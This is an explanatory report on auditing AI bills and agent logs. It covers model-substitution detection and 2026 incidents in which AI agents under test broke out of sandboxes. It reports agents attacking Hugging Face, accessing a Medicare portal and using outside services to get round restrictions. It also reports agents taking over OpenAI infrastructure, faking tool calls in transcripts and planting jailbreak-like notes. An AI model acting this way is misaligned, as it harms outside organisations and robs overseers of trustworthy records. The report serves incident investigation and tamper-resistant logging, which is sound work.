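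Du and colleagues tested TokenProv on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With TokenProv, the system handled requests at 94.4% to 107.4% of its normal rate. The results above 100% are probably noise, since speeds varied between runs on the shared processors. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent bills in one set of tests and accepted 100 honest ones. A simpler system that also matched signed records did equally well, so the matching probably accounts for most of that success.

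The speed figures come from runs in which the developer only signed its own token counts, and a signed count can still be false. TokenProv's full design therefore requires trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof to tie the count to the model's computation.

Du and colleagues measured proofs separately and found that they took about 0.15 seconds of computing per call. Those proofs covered the arithmetic of the charge and its link to the request, but not the model's computation. It's still unclear how much computing it would take to prove the number of hidden tokens on a large commercial model.

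### When a different model answered

A correct token count can also produce the wrong charge if the tokens came from a cheaper model than the one billed. The response normally includes a model name, which the harness copies into its log. If the two names match, that shows only that the harness copied the name correctly.

If the wholesaler buys through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple choices, such as asking the model to pick a number from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, the method detected most full substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

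The test works without the developer's help, but it assumes the official service runs the right model, so it can't show whether the developer itself switched models. A reseller that changes the standing instructions may fail the test even if it runs the right model. A reseller that recognises the test questions can pass by sending those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, checks answers against the auditor's own copy of the claimed model. The copy calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in each returned answer. Honest services use different settings, which tend to shift these likelihoods for all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. A count that is too high suggests that another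 model wrote some of the answers.

API-TAIL can detect a seller that substitutes only a fraction of its answers. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the chance of detection was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings, detected nothing at 10% substitution in the test settings where the researchers could compare them. But API-TAIL completely missed one case, in which an earlier release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the newer one.

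A reseller is harder to catch if it switches models partway through a conversation. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), leaving the claimed model's text in the conversation history could help hide the switch. A test that gave the official model the same history detected 81% of such switches between closed models, but it needed repeated calls to the official service.

### Recomputing a sample

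Recomputation would test the developer's record more directly. The developer stores each request with the exact model version, the settings and the random values used to choose between likely tokens, and gives an auditor a hash of those records. The auditor then picks a sample, runs the requests again on the same model and compares the tokens. For a reasoning model, the rerun would also produce the hidden tokens, so the auditor could check both which model ran and the charge for hidden tokens, which is the largest on the invoice.

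The sampling formula applies here too. If 10% of requests went to another model and a rerun always revealed the switch, 30 randomly chosen requests would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to choose the sample after receiving the hash; otherwise the developer could run only the selected requests honestly.

A rerun may not match the original output exactly. Small rounding differences between processors, or between ways of grouping requests, can change one token and then everything after it. API-TAIL got identical scores from repeated audits by processing one answer at a time with software that always does the calculations in the same way. A commercial service normally handles many requests together, so an auditor would have to reproduce those conditions or accept small differences. If the auditor accepts small differences, a compressed version of the same model might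 also pass.

API-TAIL's method is partial recomputation, since it only recalculates the probabilities for text that already exists. Fully recomputing a closed model's output would require someone the developer trusts with the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Hoque and colleagues suggest using a third party but haven't tried it.

| Method | What it can check | What the developer has to provide |
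|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether hidden reasoning looks relevant and matches the claimed length | Embeddings and a hash tree for every response |
| TokenProv with signed receipts | Whether each accepted call appears on the bill once | A signature on each acceptance and receipt |
| Comparison with the official service | Whether a reseller's answers resemble the claimed model's | Ordinary paid access |
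| Scoring with a copy of the model | Whether the claimed model could plausibly have written the answers | Public weights, or access for an auditor |
| Full recomputation | The model and the number of tokens, for the sampled requests | Weights, stored requests, settings and random values |

A customer with zero data retention would have to keep the requests itself or give up full recomputation, and even if it kept them, it would still lack the developer's random values. None of the more elaborate methods would be worth the cost for the wholesaler, whose September bill was £166. It should ask for token counts and a model version for each request, check the arithmetic, and watch the averages. A customer spending millions could reasonably negotiate for an auditor to rerun a sample.

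### What studies have found in practice

Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways that resell access to several developers' models. For GPT-4o, one gateway charged 7.6% more and another 62.8% more than their own published prices and token counts implied. The other eight charged the implied amount, as did OpenAI's official service.

A customer can get a poor deal even when the bill matches the formula. The official service counted about half the input as cached, while seven of the gateways reported no cached tokens. Lin and colleagues applied no cache discount when they calculated the expected charges for these gateways, so a missing discount doesn't show up as overbilling.

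The evidence of substitution at resellers is strong but indirect. In the same study, 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service looked like GPT-5, compared with 13% at the worst gateway. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three unofficial resellers that researchers had used in published papers. Of the 24 model services checked, 11 had the fingerprint of a different model from the one advertised. On known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so test error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

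Two of the 11 failures are hard to explain as simple fraud, because the fingerprint matched a larger model from the same family than the one the customer had requested, which wouldn't normally save the reseller money. A correct fingerprint also didn't guarantee the same quality. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint can support a finding of substitution but can't prove which model ran or what the operator intended.

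None of these studies found a developer overbilling or substituting models on its own service. The tests of resellers used the official services as their standard, so they couldn't have detected substitution there. Lin and colleagues checked an official bill only for GPT-4o, which has no charge for hidden reasoning. Hoque and colleagues showed that a developer could inflate the hidden token count and still pass three published audits, but they created the dishonest developer for their study.

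## Tracing unauthorised AI activity through records in 2026

A customer who doubts a developer's bill has a contract, an invoice and its own log, but an organisation that an AI agent enters without permission may have only its own log and may not know that anyone else has a record of the same events. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were training or testing reached the systems of outside organisations. The table covers five cases. In the last, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security had no access to OpenAI's logs and worked from traces the agents had left at other companies' services.

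| Case | Whose records showed it first | How long it went unnoticed | Who linked it to an AI system | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's security monitoring | About two days | Hugging Face recognised an AI agent system; the two companies traced it to OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face found it; OpenAI made contact about its agents' role on 20 July |
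| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's logs, in August | Six to eleven weeks | OpenAI | 10 September, by email |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's logs of its tests | Up to about four months | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 30 July |
| Three companies, May | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it | Unclear; public after a press report in September |
| 55 websites, March to 20 September | Link scanners, web archives and similar services | Up to six months | Asymmetric Security | Asymmetric published its findings on 28 September and 1 October |

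### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, agents used a malicious dataset to run commands on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several related signals revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It then used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions from the intrusion and produce a timeline in hours instead of days.

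Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. Any firm that plans to read attack logs with an AI model should check beforehand that the model will process them.

The log showed thousands of actions spread across many short-lived environments, so Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was responsible. It couldn't tell which model the system used, and it said so when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to the police.

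OpenAI's records covered its own side of the activity. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in a sandbox meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

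On 5 July, another alert led responders to Artifactory, the store of software packages that the agents shared. Agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline and fixed the flaw, then resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the messages between agents mattered. OpenAI had several relevant records before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff had treated them as evidence of separate problems.

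On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.) On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity started a new investigation at OpenAI, which led to an account at another company where the agents had been storing files.

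Responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face again. Three details matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had taken them.
- Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory.
- The same outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

A shared credential alone would have been weaker evidence, since two unrelated attackers can obtain the same one. The agents, for example, had found 14 user credentials in a public dataset. The hostname is much harder to explain without OpenAI's involvement. Together, the details served as an unplanned correlation identifier. The match came from a request about credentials rather than a scheduled comparison.

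The comparison also settled only what happened in the July attack. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and a small program for relaying web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Hugging Face's July disclosure doesn't mention the May activity, so a comparison limited to the weekend of the attack would have missed it.

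### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training session on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the access in August. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's models had accessed public and non-public files on Australian health service websites, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*.

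The government learned of it slowly even after OpenAI knew. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, also drawing on the *Financial Times*, cites Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI emailed a public address on 10 September. The message took five days to reach the country's cyber security department. ABC Color's *La IA de OpenAI extrajo datos de empresas y agencias gubernamentales* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have informed the authorities sooner.

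The email arrived 84 days after the agent opened the files. An organisation that keeps its web server logs for 60 days would have deleted the entries by then, leaving the developer's log as the only record of what the agent took. A developer that finds such access in its own log should send the affected organisation the time, source address and file names immediately, without waiting to finish its own investigation, and ask it to stop deleting logs.

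An agent opening files on a public portal probably also looks much more like ordinary traffic than the thousands of hostile actions at Hugging Face did. That may be why the two cases were discovered so differently.

### Anthropic's and Google's tests

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that Anthropic found three incidents by reviewing 141,006 completed test runs. In each, a Claude model taking part in a hacking exercise had accessed an outside organisation's production systems. Another company ran the test environment, which was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

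A small random sample of the runs would probably have missed all three. A network log might have worked better, because an offline environment should make no outside connections. An automatic alert on the first connection would probably have exposed the configuration error in April, before anyone had to read a transcript.

Google's Gemini model accessed systems at three companies in May, during a security exercise in which Google had deliberately allowed internet access. Because outside connections were expected, checking the log for them would not have been enough to identify the intrusions. Google would also have needed a list of permitted targets. It confirmed the incident only after a press report in September. It is unclear whether Google's logs, the companies' logs or someone else's revealed the activity first, so the case offers little evidence about how well record-keeping worked.

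### Traces at outside services

Some agents that couldn't reach a website directly used other services, such as Urlquery, to visit it for them. Urlquery opens a submitted link in a browser and records what happens, mainly so that people can examine suspicious pages safely. An agent could get around its restrictions by submitting a link and reading the result, but this also left a record with a company that had no part in running the agent.

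The Indian Express's *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) lists web archives, link shorteners and a push-notification service among the other tools the agents used. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report that their team at Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours collecting such traces from public sources. They found that agents had got into staging environments (private test versions of websites). They also found probes of many other sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Mayo Clinic.

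One trace was a request for Australian prescription statistics for local areas in Victoria, posted as a wiki page on 21 June under the name ResearchHelperY. An administrator later deleted the page, but another website had preserved a copy. Other outsiders had already been finding such traces. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had identified agents' messages on a German wiki and then activity on further sites.

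These traces are good evidence that somebody requested a page, but often poor evidence of what the site returned. Accounts differ on what came back from the 55 websites. Smalley (2026) writes in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents accessed data from all 55, most of it public. In their full report, Majid and colleagues describe the wider set of sites, including the SEC's, as probed. The SEC said nobody had accessed private information.

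The agents created temporary email inboxes and private Urlquery accounts, and some of their methods left records that were erased or not public. Majid and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. Pippa Thompson, a co-founder of Asymmetric, told the *Financial Times* that the agents may have been "deliberately using these tools to cover their tracks". But the company couldn't establish whether they had done so on purpose or the test's restrictions had pushed them towards those tools.

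Identifying the developer from public traces also takes some inference, because a username such as ResearchHelperY doesn't prove whose model wrote the message. OpenAI could search its own logs for the same links and messages, and each website's owner could check the server log for what the site returned. A match across all three records would show who sent the request, how it travelled and what the agent received. According to Antena 3, Zainab Ali Majid told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI has the main access to the agents' reasoning logs and that the affected organisations also hold some records. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was reviewing misaligned activity and notifying organisations when it identified possible effects on their systems. It said most of the activity was "routine research tasks".

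### OpenAI's search of its own logs

Reading the developer's logs takes a great deal of work. OpenAI states in its technical report that it reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of task attempts in past training and evaluation runs. It also says hindsight made it better at finding behaviour like that in the Hugging Face attack. Many of the relevant entries had existed for weeks, but nobody had been searching for the right patterns.

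Cross gives three figures for the wider review as of early October: 50 petabytes of data, a cost of $500,000 a day and more than 100 organisations notified. The article doesn't give a source for any of them. OpenAI's statement to the *Financial Times* supports the claims that there is a review and that organisations were notified, but none of the figures. The figures should be treated as unconfirmed until OpenAI or a named official publishes them.

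If they are right, 60 days of searching would cost $30 million. Fifty petabytes would be about seven million times the yearly log that Sharif estimates for an agent writing 10,000 entries a day. Few deployers could afford a search on that scale, which is another reason to log outside connections in separate, searchable fields.

Some events can be discovered only through the developer's search. For example, Cross describes an OpenAI agent that inserted "jailbreak-like instructions" into its own internal notes, an action that no bank, courier or website would have a record of.

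### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders read some of its logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

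OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the researchers read came from the final week, 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the messages that agents had exchanged since May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's investigation and of its planned fixes.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for datasets. They could read the logs only in the company's offices, according to *New York Times* reporting carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The researchers acknowledge that some of their drafting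 and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the *Times* that the investigation covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

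#### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The researchers could compare a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions, with a copy of the agents' message board. The agents had written their messages as folder names in the package store Artifactory, so the messages were stored separately from the transcripts. EDRM's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* points out that a private reasoning trace differs from a message left for another agent, although either can show how an incident developed.

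On their second visit, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the first search found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

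OpenAI had assembled most of that set, about 285 transcripts in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This shows how much a keyword search can miss even when the developer knows what happened. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found by searching the ExploitGym runs for the message board's location, some of which the researchers already had. In a new test, 93 of 100 messages could be traced to the exact action that had written them, six could be traced only to an agent that had probably written them, and one could not be traced.

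Wijk and colleagues estimate from this that the final set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Many transcripts had short gaps, often because a test environment had reset and wiped its latest entries. This completeness test worked because the sample came from the board rather than from the transcripts OpenAI had chosen.

The weakness is that OpenAI supplied both records. It copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that might have let them edit the messages. The researchers found no sign of successful edits but couldn't rule them out. Agents also communicated by other routes, so even a complete copy of the board would not have included all their messages.

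#### Missing times and faked tool calls

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the researchers had to estimate them from points where a transcript happened to show the time, such as when an agent ran a command that printed the date. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that the researchers could check their method. The estimates would have been unnecessary if every entry had included a timestamp.

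At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked tool calls. The agents had altered the system that ran their commands, so the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Every example the researchers found was a small, obvious experiment, but a more careful fake would have been harder to spot.

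OpenAI said in its technical report, published the same day, that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI meant other logs or other attempts. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't raise the conflict in their own.

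#### AI models as log-readers

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the *Times* that the reasoning in the transcripts often swayed these agents and that the dominant problem was their "very credulous" analysis.

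In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the log-reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second log-reader suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Another log-reader missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.

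The log-readers also missed evidence, especially when their instructions were broad. A general search for deception missed the faked tool calls. A later search for tampering found many of them but missed some, including fakes by the agent that had started the message board. Models did little better at spotting altered records in the *Hearsay* experiments, even though they could search for a specific kind of change.

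These errors affect some findings more than others. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on a model's classification of the transcripts, so it is less certain than the count of more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. OpenAI describes the agents' motive as finding solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how its scoring worked. Of 100 transcripts classified by a model, 97 showed an interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so most agents seem to have wanted both.

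The researchers say they could not have done an investigation of this size in the time they had without AI log-readers. But using a model that took part in the attack was an avoidable risk, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, provided OpenAI agreed to let it read the logs. The researchers could also have planted a few known events in copies of the transcripts to measure how many each log-reader missed.

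### Comparing records or searching one's own

Only the Hugging Face case depended on two organisations comparing their records. Hugging Face had already found the break-in with its own monitoring, and the comparison identified the intruder. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by searching its own records, and Anthropic found its three incidents the same way. Asymmetric combined traces from several outside services but had no developer's log to compare them with. METR compared two records, both from OpenAI, to measure how much of a known incident it could see.

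OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on the same day that OpenAI asked about the credentials. They started comparing records late because neither company had reason to suspect that the other held the matching record. The searches of past runs found incidents weeks or months after they happened. The people affected by the quieter incidents depended on the developer to tell them, and a developer may have motives for staying silent.

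Developers could start these comparisons much earlier. When a test system makes an outside connection that nobody can explain, the developer could immediately send the receiving service the time, the source address and any credential the agent used. The service could then look for that specific entry in its log and report what the agent did there while both sides still had their records.

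## Tampering, and collusion between record-keepers

OpenAI supplied both records that METR compared to test whether the transcripts were complete. Comparing two records can't expose a false entry if one party shaped both, or if the record-keepers agreed to give the same false account.

The table orders the threats by who has to take part, starting with what one dishonest party can do alone.

| Who takes part | What they do | Sign it leaves | Countermeasure | Limit |
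|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever writes the log | Edit or delete old entries | The log no longer matches an earlier checkpoint | Checkpoints held outside | Entries since the last checkpoint |
| Whoever writes the log | Leave an entry out from the start | An unmatched entry in another party's log | Comparison with a second record | Actions the second writer can't see |
| The agent or its operator | Act where nothing records | None in the logs; perhaps an invoice or a complaint | Blocking other routes | Routes nobody thought of |
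| The operator of a shared log | Withhold entries from a search | None in the reply | Several logs, a full download, or proof of a complete answer | Receipts that nobody published |
| The operator of a shared log | Show different readers different logs | Two signed versions of the log at the same size | Witnesses | Too many dishonest witnesses |
| A receiving service, perhaps with the agent's operator | Sign a false receipt | No trace at other services that should have one | A third record | Actions that involve only one service |
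| The developer and its customer | Both stay silent | A record or complaint from somebody affected | Unannounced checks against a third record | Events that touched nobody else |

### One party acting alone

The company that hosts the wholesaler's harness could rewrite the September log in December. Hash chains reveal the change only to someone who holds an earlier checkpoint, so the wholesaler should give its checkpoints to a holder that the hosting company doesn't pay. Two holders are safer, because one might lose its copy or agree to replace it.

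Leaving an entry out from the start is harder to detect, since no checkpoint covered it. Numbering can help if another party issues the numbers. Suppose the authorization server gives each booking a one-time token with the next number in sequence. If the harness's log uses tokens 181, 182 and 184, somebody should ask the courier about 183. The agent may never have used that token, so the gap doesn't prove that the harness dropped a booking. If the harness numbers its own entries, the numbers offer no protection, because it can skip a booking and give the next number to the one after it.

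The agent could also use a rival courier through a route that no gateway covers. Figuera calls this a suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limit of signed receipts. Without receipts, the owner can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests requiring regular "heartbeat" receipts from a designated group of services, but the first version of Sello doesn't specify how they would work. A missing heartbeat would show that the agent had stopped reporting. But an agent that kept up its heartbeats while using the rival courier would still look normal, so blocking the uncovered routes is probably the better defence.

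### Withheld entries

If services publish their receipts in a shared log, the wholesaler also has to trust the log's operator. Suppose the log contains 20 receipts for the dispatch agent and the operator returns only ten. All ten carry valid signatures and proofs that they are in the log, but nothing in the reply shows that the other ten exist.

The operator may have deliberately left out the missing receipts, the search index may be incomplete, or, as Figuera points out, those receipts may be in a different log. The wholesaler would see the same ten receipts in every case.

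There are several ways to find the missing receipts:

- The courier can publish in several logs. If different organisations run them and the wholesaler searches them all, a dishonest operator can hide a receipt only with every other operator's help.
- The wholesaler can download a whole log. A million Sello receipts a day would add about 467 MB, not counting the proofs. A large firm could manage that easily, though it is a lot of work for someone with a few dozen bookings.
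- The operator can sign a statement that its answer includes every match up to a given log size. Figuera points to a draft from the SCITT group at the Internet Engineering Task Force as a step in this direction. The signature doesn't stop the operator from lying. But if the courier kept a missing receipt and its proof of inclusion, the wholesaler could show that the operator had signed a false statement.

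A log can also prove that an answer is complete by keeping a second Merkle tree sorted by label, so that all receipts for one token are next to each other. The operator returns those receipts with the entries just before and after them, and proves that all these entries are consecutive in the tree. This shows that the operator hasn't left out any receipt in the tree with that label. The sorted tree must still contain everything in the main log, which someone with a full copy of the log can check by rebuilding the tree.

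None of these methods can find a receipt that the courier never published. If an operator refused a receipt, the courier would at least know, because it wouldn't get a proof of inclusion back.

### Different versions for different readers

A log operator could keep two versions of the log, showing the auditor one with a £300 shipment and the wholesaler one without it. Each version would have its own Merkle root, and its proofs would verify against that root. The wholesaler and the auditor would discover the difference if they compared roots for the same log size. Because the operator would have signed both roots, the two together would also prove that the operator had cheated.

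Some logs use witnesses because readers may never compare roots. A witness stores the last root it signed. Before countersigning a new root from the operator, it requires proof that the new log contains the old one unchanged, with entries added only at the end. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must cheat for an operator to get two conflicting versions of a log accepted. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept any three signatures. The operator can show one version to witnesses A, B and C and the other to C, D and E. Only C has to be dishonest, because the rest each see a single consistent log. If readers require four signatures, any two groups of four share at least three members, so at least three witnesses would have to cheat.

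If readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign two conflicting versions of the log for readers to accept both. Requiring every witness to sign would give the strongest protection, but one witness with a broken server could then stop the log.

These witnesses check only that everyone sees the same growing log, not whether the courier delivered anything, so a false receipt gets the same countersignatures as a true one.

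### False receipts

Suppose the hosting company passes on courier charges to the wholesaler and arranges with the courier to bill for a delivery that never happened. The courier signs a receipt with its genuine key. If the receipt also needs a signature from the agent's side, the hosting company supplies it. Requiring both signatures protects the hosting company and the courier from each other, but it can't protect the wholesaler when they collude.

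The best evidence would come from others who should have been involved in the delivery. The warehouse would have no record of packing the parcel, and the customer in Bristol wouldn't have received it. Figuera recommends the same check for agents that use several services, since a genuine action should leave a receipt at each one. The check can give a useful warning, but Figuera acknowledges that it isn't a cryptographic guarantee. Sello also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest. If an action involves only the courier, there is no other record to compare with the courier's receipt.

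A service could also sign an old event again to make one booking look like two. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signer, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. But the service writes the time itself, so it can avoid this check by giving the copy a later time. The wholesaler would have a better chance of spotting the duplicate if the courier included the same correlation identifier in both receipts.

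### When the developer and its customer prefer silence

A developer and its customer may both want to hide the same event. Suppose the wholesaler's dispatch agent emails one buyer's order history to another. The wholesaler fears complaints and perhaps a fine, and the developer fears publicity about its model. If both delete the exchange from their records, the records will still match.

Two record-keepers might not need to agree on anything. Each could delete its records when its normal retention period ends, without asking what the other had kept. An outsider would then find a gap in both sets of records, each plausibly explained by a retention policy.

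There is no publicly known case of a developer and a customer colluding over AI logs. This is only mildly reassuring, because successful collusion would leave little for an outsider to document.

Checkpoints that either party gave to an outsider before the event became embarrassing would reveal a later deletion, but not an entry that both parties left out from the start. Gaps covering the same few minutes in both logs would deserve an explanation, though a shared outage could cause them.

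The most useful check is an unannounced comparison with a third party's record. An auditor could pick a week, obtain the mail provider's log of deliveries for it, and look for each email in the other two logs. With advance notice, the record-keepers could restore that week's missing entries or invent an explanation. The auditor also needs a right to see the third party's record, which the wholesaler's contract with the developer can't grant because the mail provider isn't a party to it. If an event involved nobody else, there may be no third record.

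### PeerReview

The witnesses described above check that a log only grows. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives witnesses a larger role in networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. Each computer keeps its own sealed log, and its witnesses, a group of other computers, check whether it followed the rules.

It works like this:

1. When computer A sends a message to computer B, it first logs the message. It attaches a signed statement of the entry's number and hash, which commits A to everything in its log up to that point.
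2. B logs the message with A's statement and returns a signed statement of its own. Each now has evidence that the other logged the exchange. B can't invent a message from A, because the entry would lack A's signature.
3. Both forward the statements they receive to the other computer's witnesses. A witness regularly asks the computer for all the entries between the oldest and newest statements. If the computer has kept separate logs for different partners, it can't produce one chain that fits every statement.
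4. The witness runs a reference copy of the computer's software from a saved starting point and feeds it the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witness has proof of a fault that anyone can check.

To see why step 3 matters, suppose a server with 10 units of storage to lend promises 5 to one customer and 8 to another at the same time. Each customer sees a proper request and a proper answer. If the server keeps two logs, it could show each customer a history that shows no wrongdoing, but the witnesses receive statements from both customers.

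The guarantee depends on either the computer itself or at least one of its witnesses being honest. If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest computer, even indirectly, every honest computer eventually either has proof against at least one of the computers involved or suspects it permanently. PeerReview never produces proof against an honest computer. A computer that ignores a message or refuses to hand over its log is only suspected, because its connection may be broken, and it can clear itself by answering.

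Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on an email system in which three computers held the working copies of a stored item and claimed that it didn't exist. It exposed all three after their first false answer. The computer that had stored the item and the one that asked for it were never online at the same time, so neither could have caught the lie by talking to the other.

#### What PeerReview can't expose

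A computer can report a false fact about the outside world without breaking any rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The log records the false reading, and the replay uses it as an input. Detecting the lie requires another weather station or a satellite image, just as detecting a false receipt requires a third record.

PeerReview also can't expose a fault that only accomplices saw. If one dishonest computer sends an improper request to another, and the second hides the request and otherwise behaves normally, no honest computer receives any evidence of it. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that such a fault matters little in practice, because the dishonest computers appear to the honest ones to be following the rules. That argument is reasonable for a file server, but it is less reassuring if the hidden message contains customers'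 medical records, since the people harmed may not run a computer in the network.

#### Costs, and use with AI agents

The checks can add a lot of network traffic and reduce server capacity. With five witnesses per computer, the email system's average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. A file server that checked two others could handle only about a third as many requests, although postponing the checks to quiet periods recovered most of the loss during short bursts.

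Replay also requires software that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. A language model may not, so it could fail the check without any tampering. A more practical design would log the model's replies as inputs to the harness and replay only the harness. A witness could then prove, for example, that the model's reply specified a delivery to Bristol but the harness booked one to Bath.

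The reference copy also has to be right. Replaying SWE-agent wouldn't flag its missing replies, because the reference copy would drop them too. Witnesses also see everything they replay, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping secret keys and private text out of the checked part. That would be hard for an agent that handles customers' addresses.

### Why independence matters more than number

PeerReview needs only one honest witness, so adding witnesses seems an easy way to make a check safer. If each witness independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that three are all corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

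Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of something that corrupts all three at once, such as a stolen password that opens every log. The three can fail together through this common cause or, in the other 95% of cases, by coincidence. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly 51 times the original risk.

For *n* record-keepers, each corrupt with probability *p*, and a common cause with probability *c*, the chance that all of them fail is

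*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*n*.

| Record-keepers | No common cause | 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Two record-keepers with nothing in common are safer than five that share this weakness. Going from three record-keepers to five barely changes the figure in the last column, while halving the chance of the common cause would lower the figure for three to about 2.6%.

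The calculation probably understates how much independence helps, because three record-keepers corrupted for unrelated reasons would also have to make the same false entries, or comparing their records would show a mismatch. Record-keepers corrupted by a common cause are much more likely to do that.

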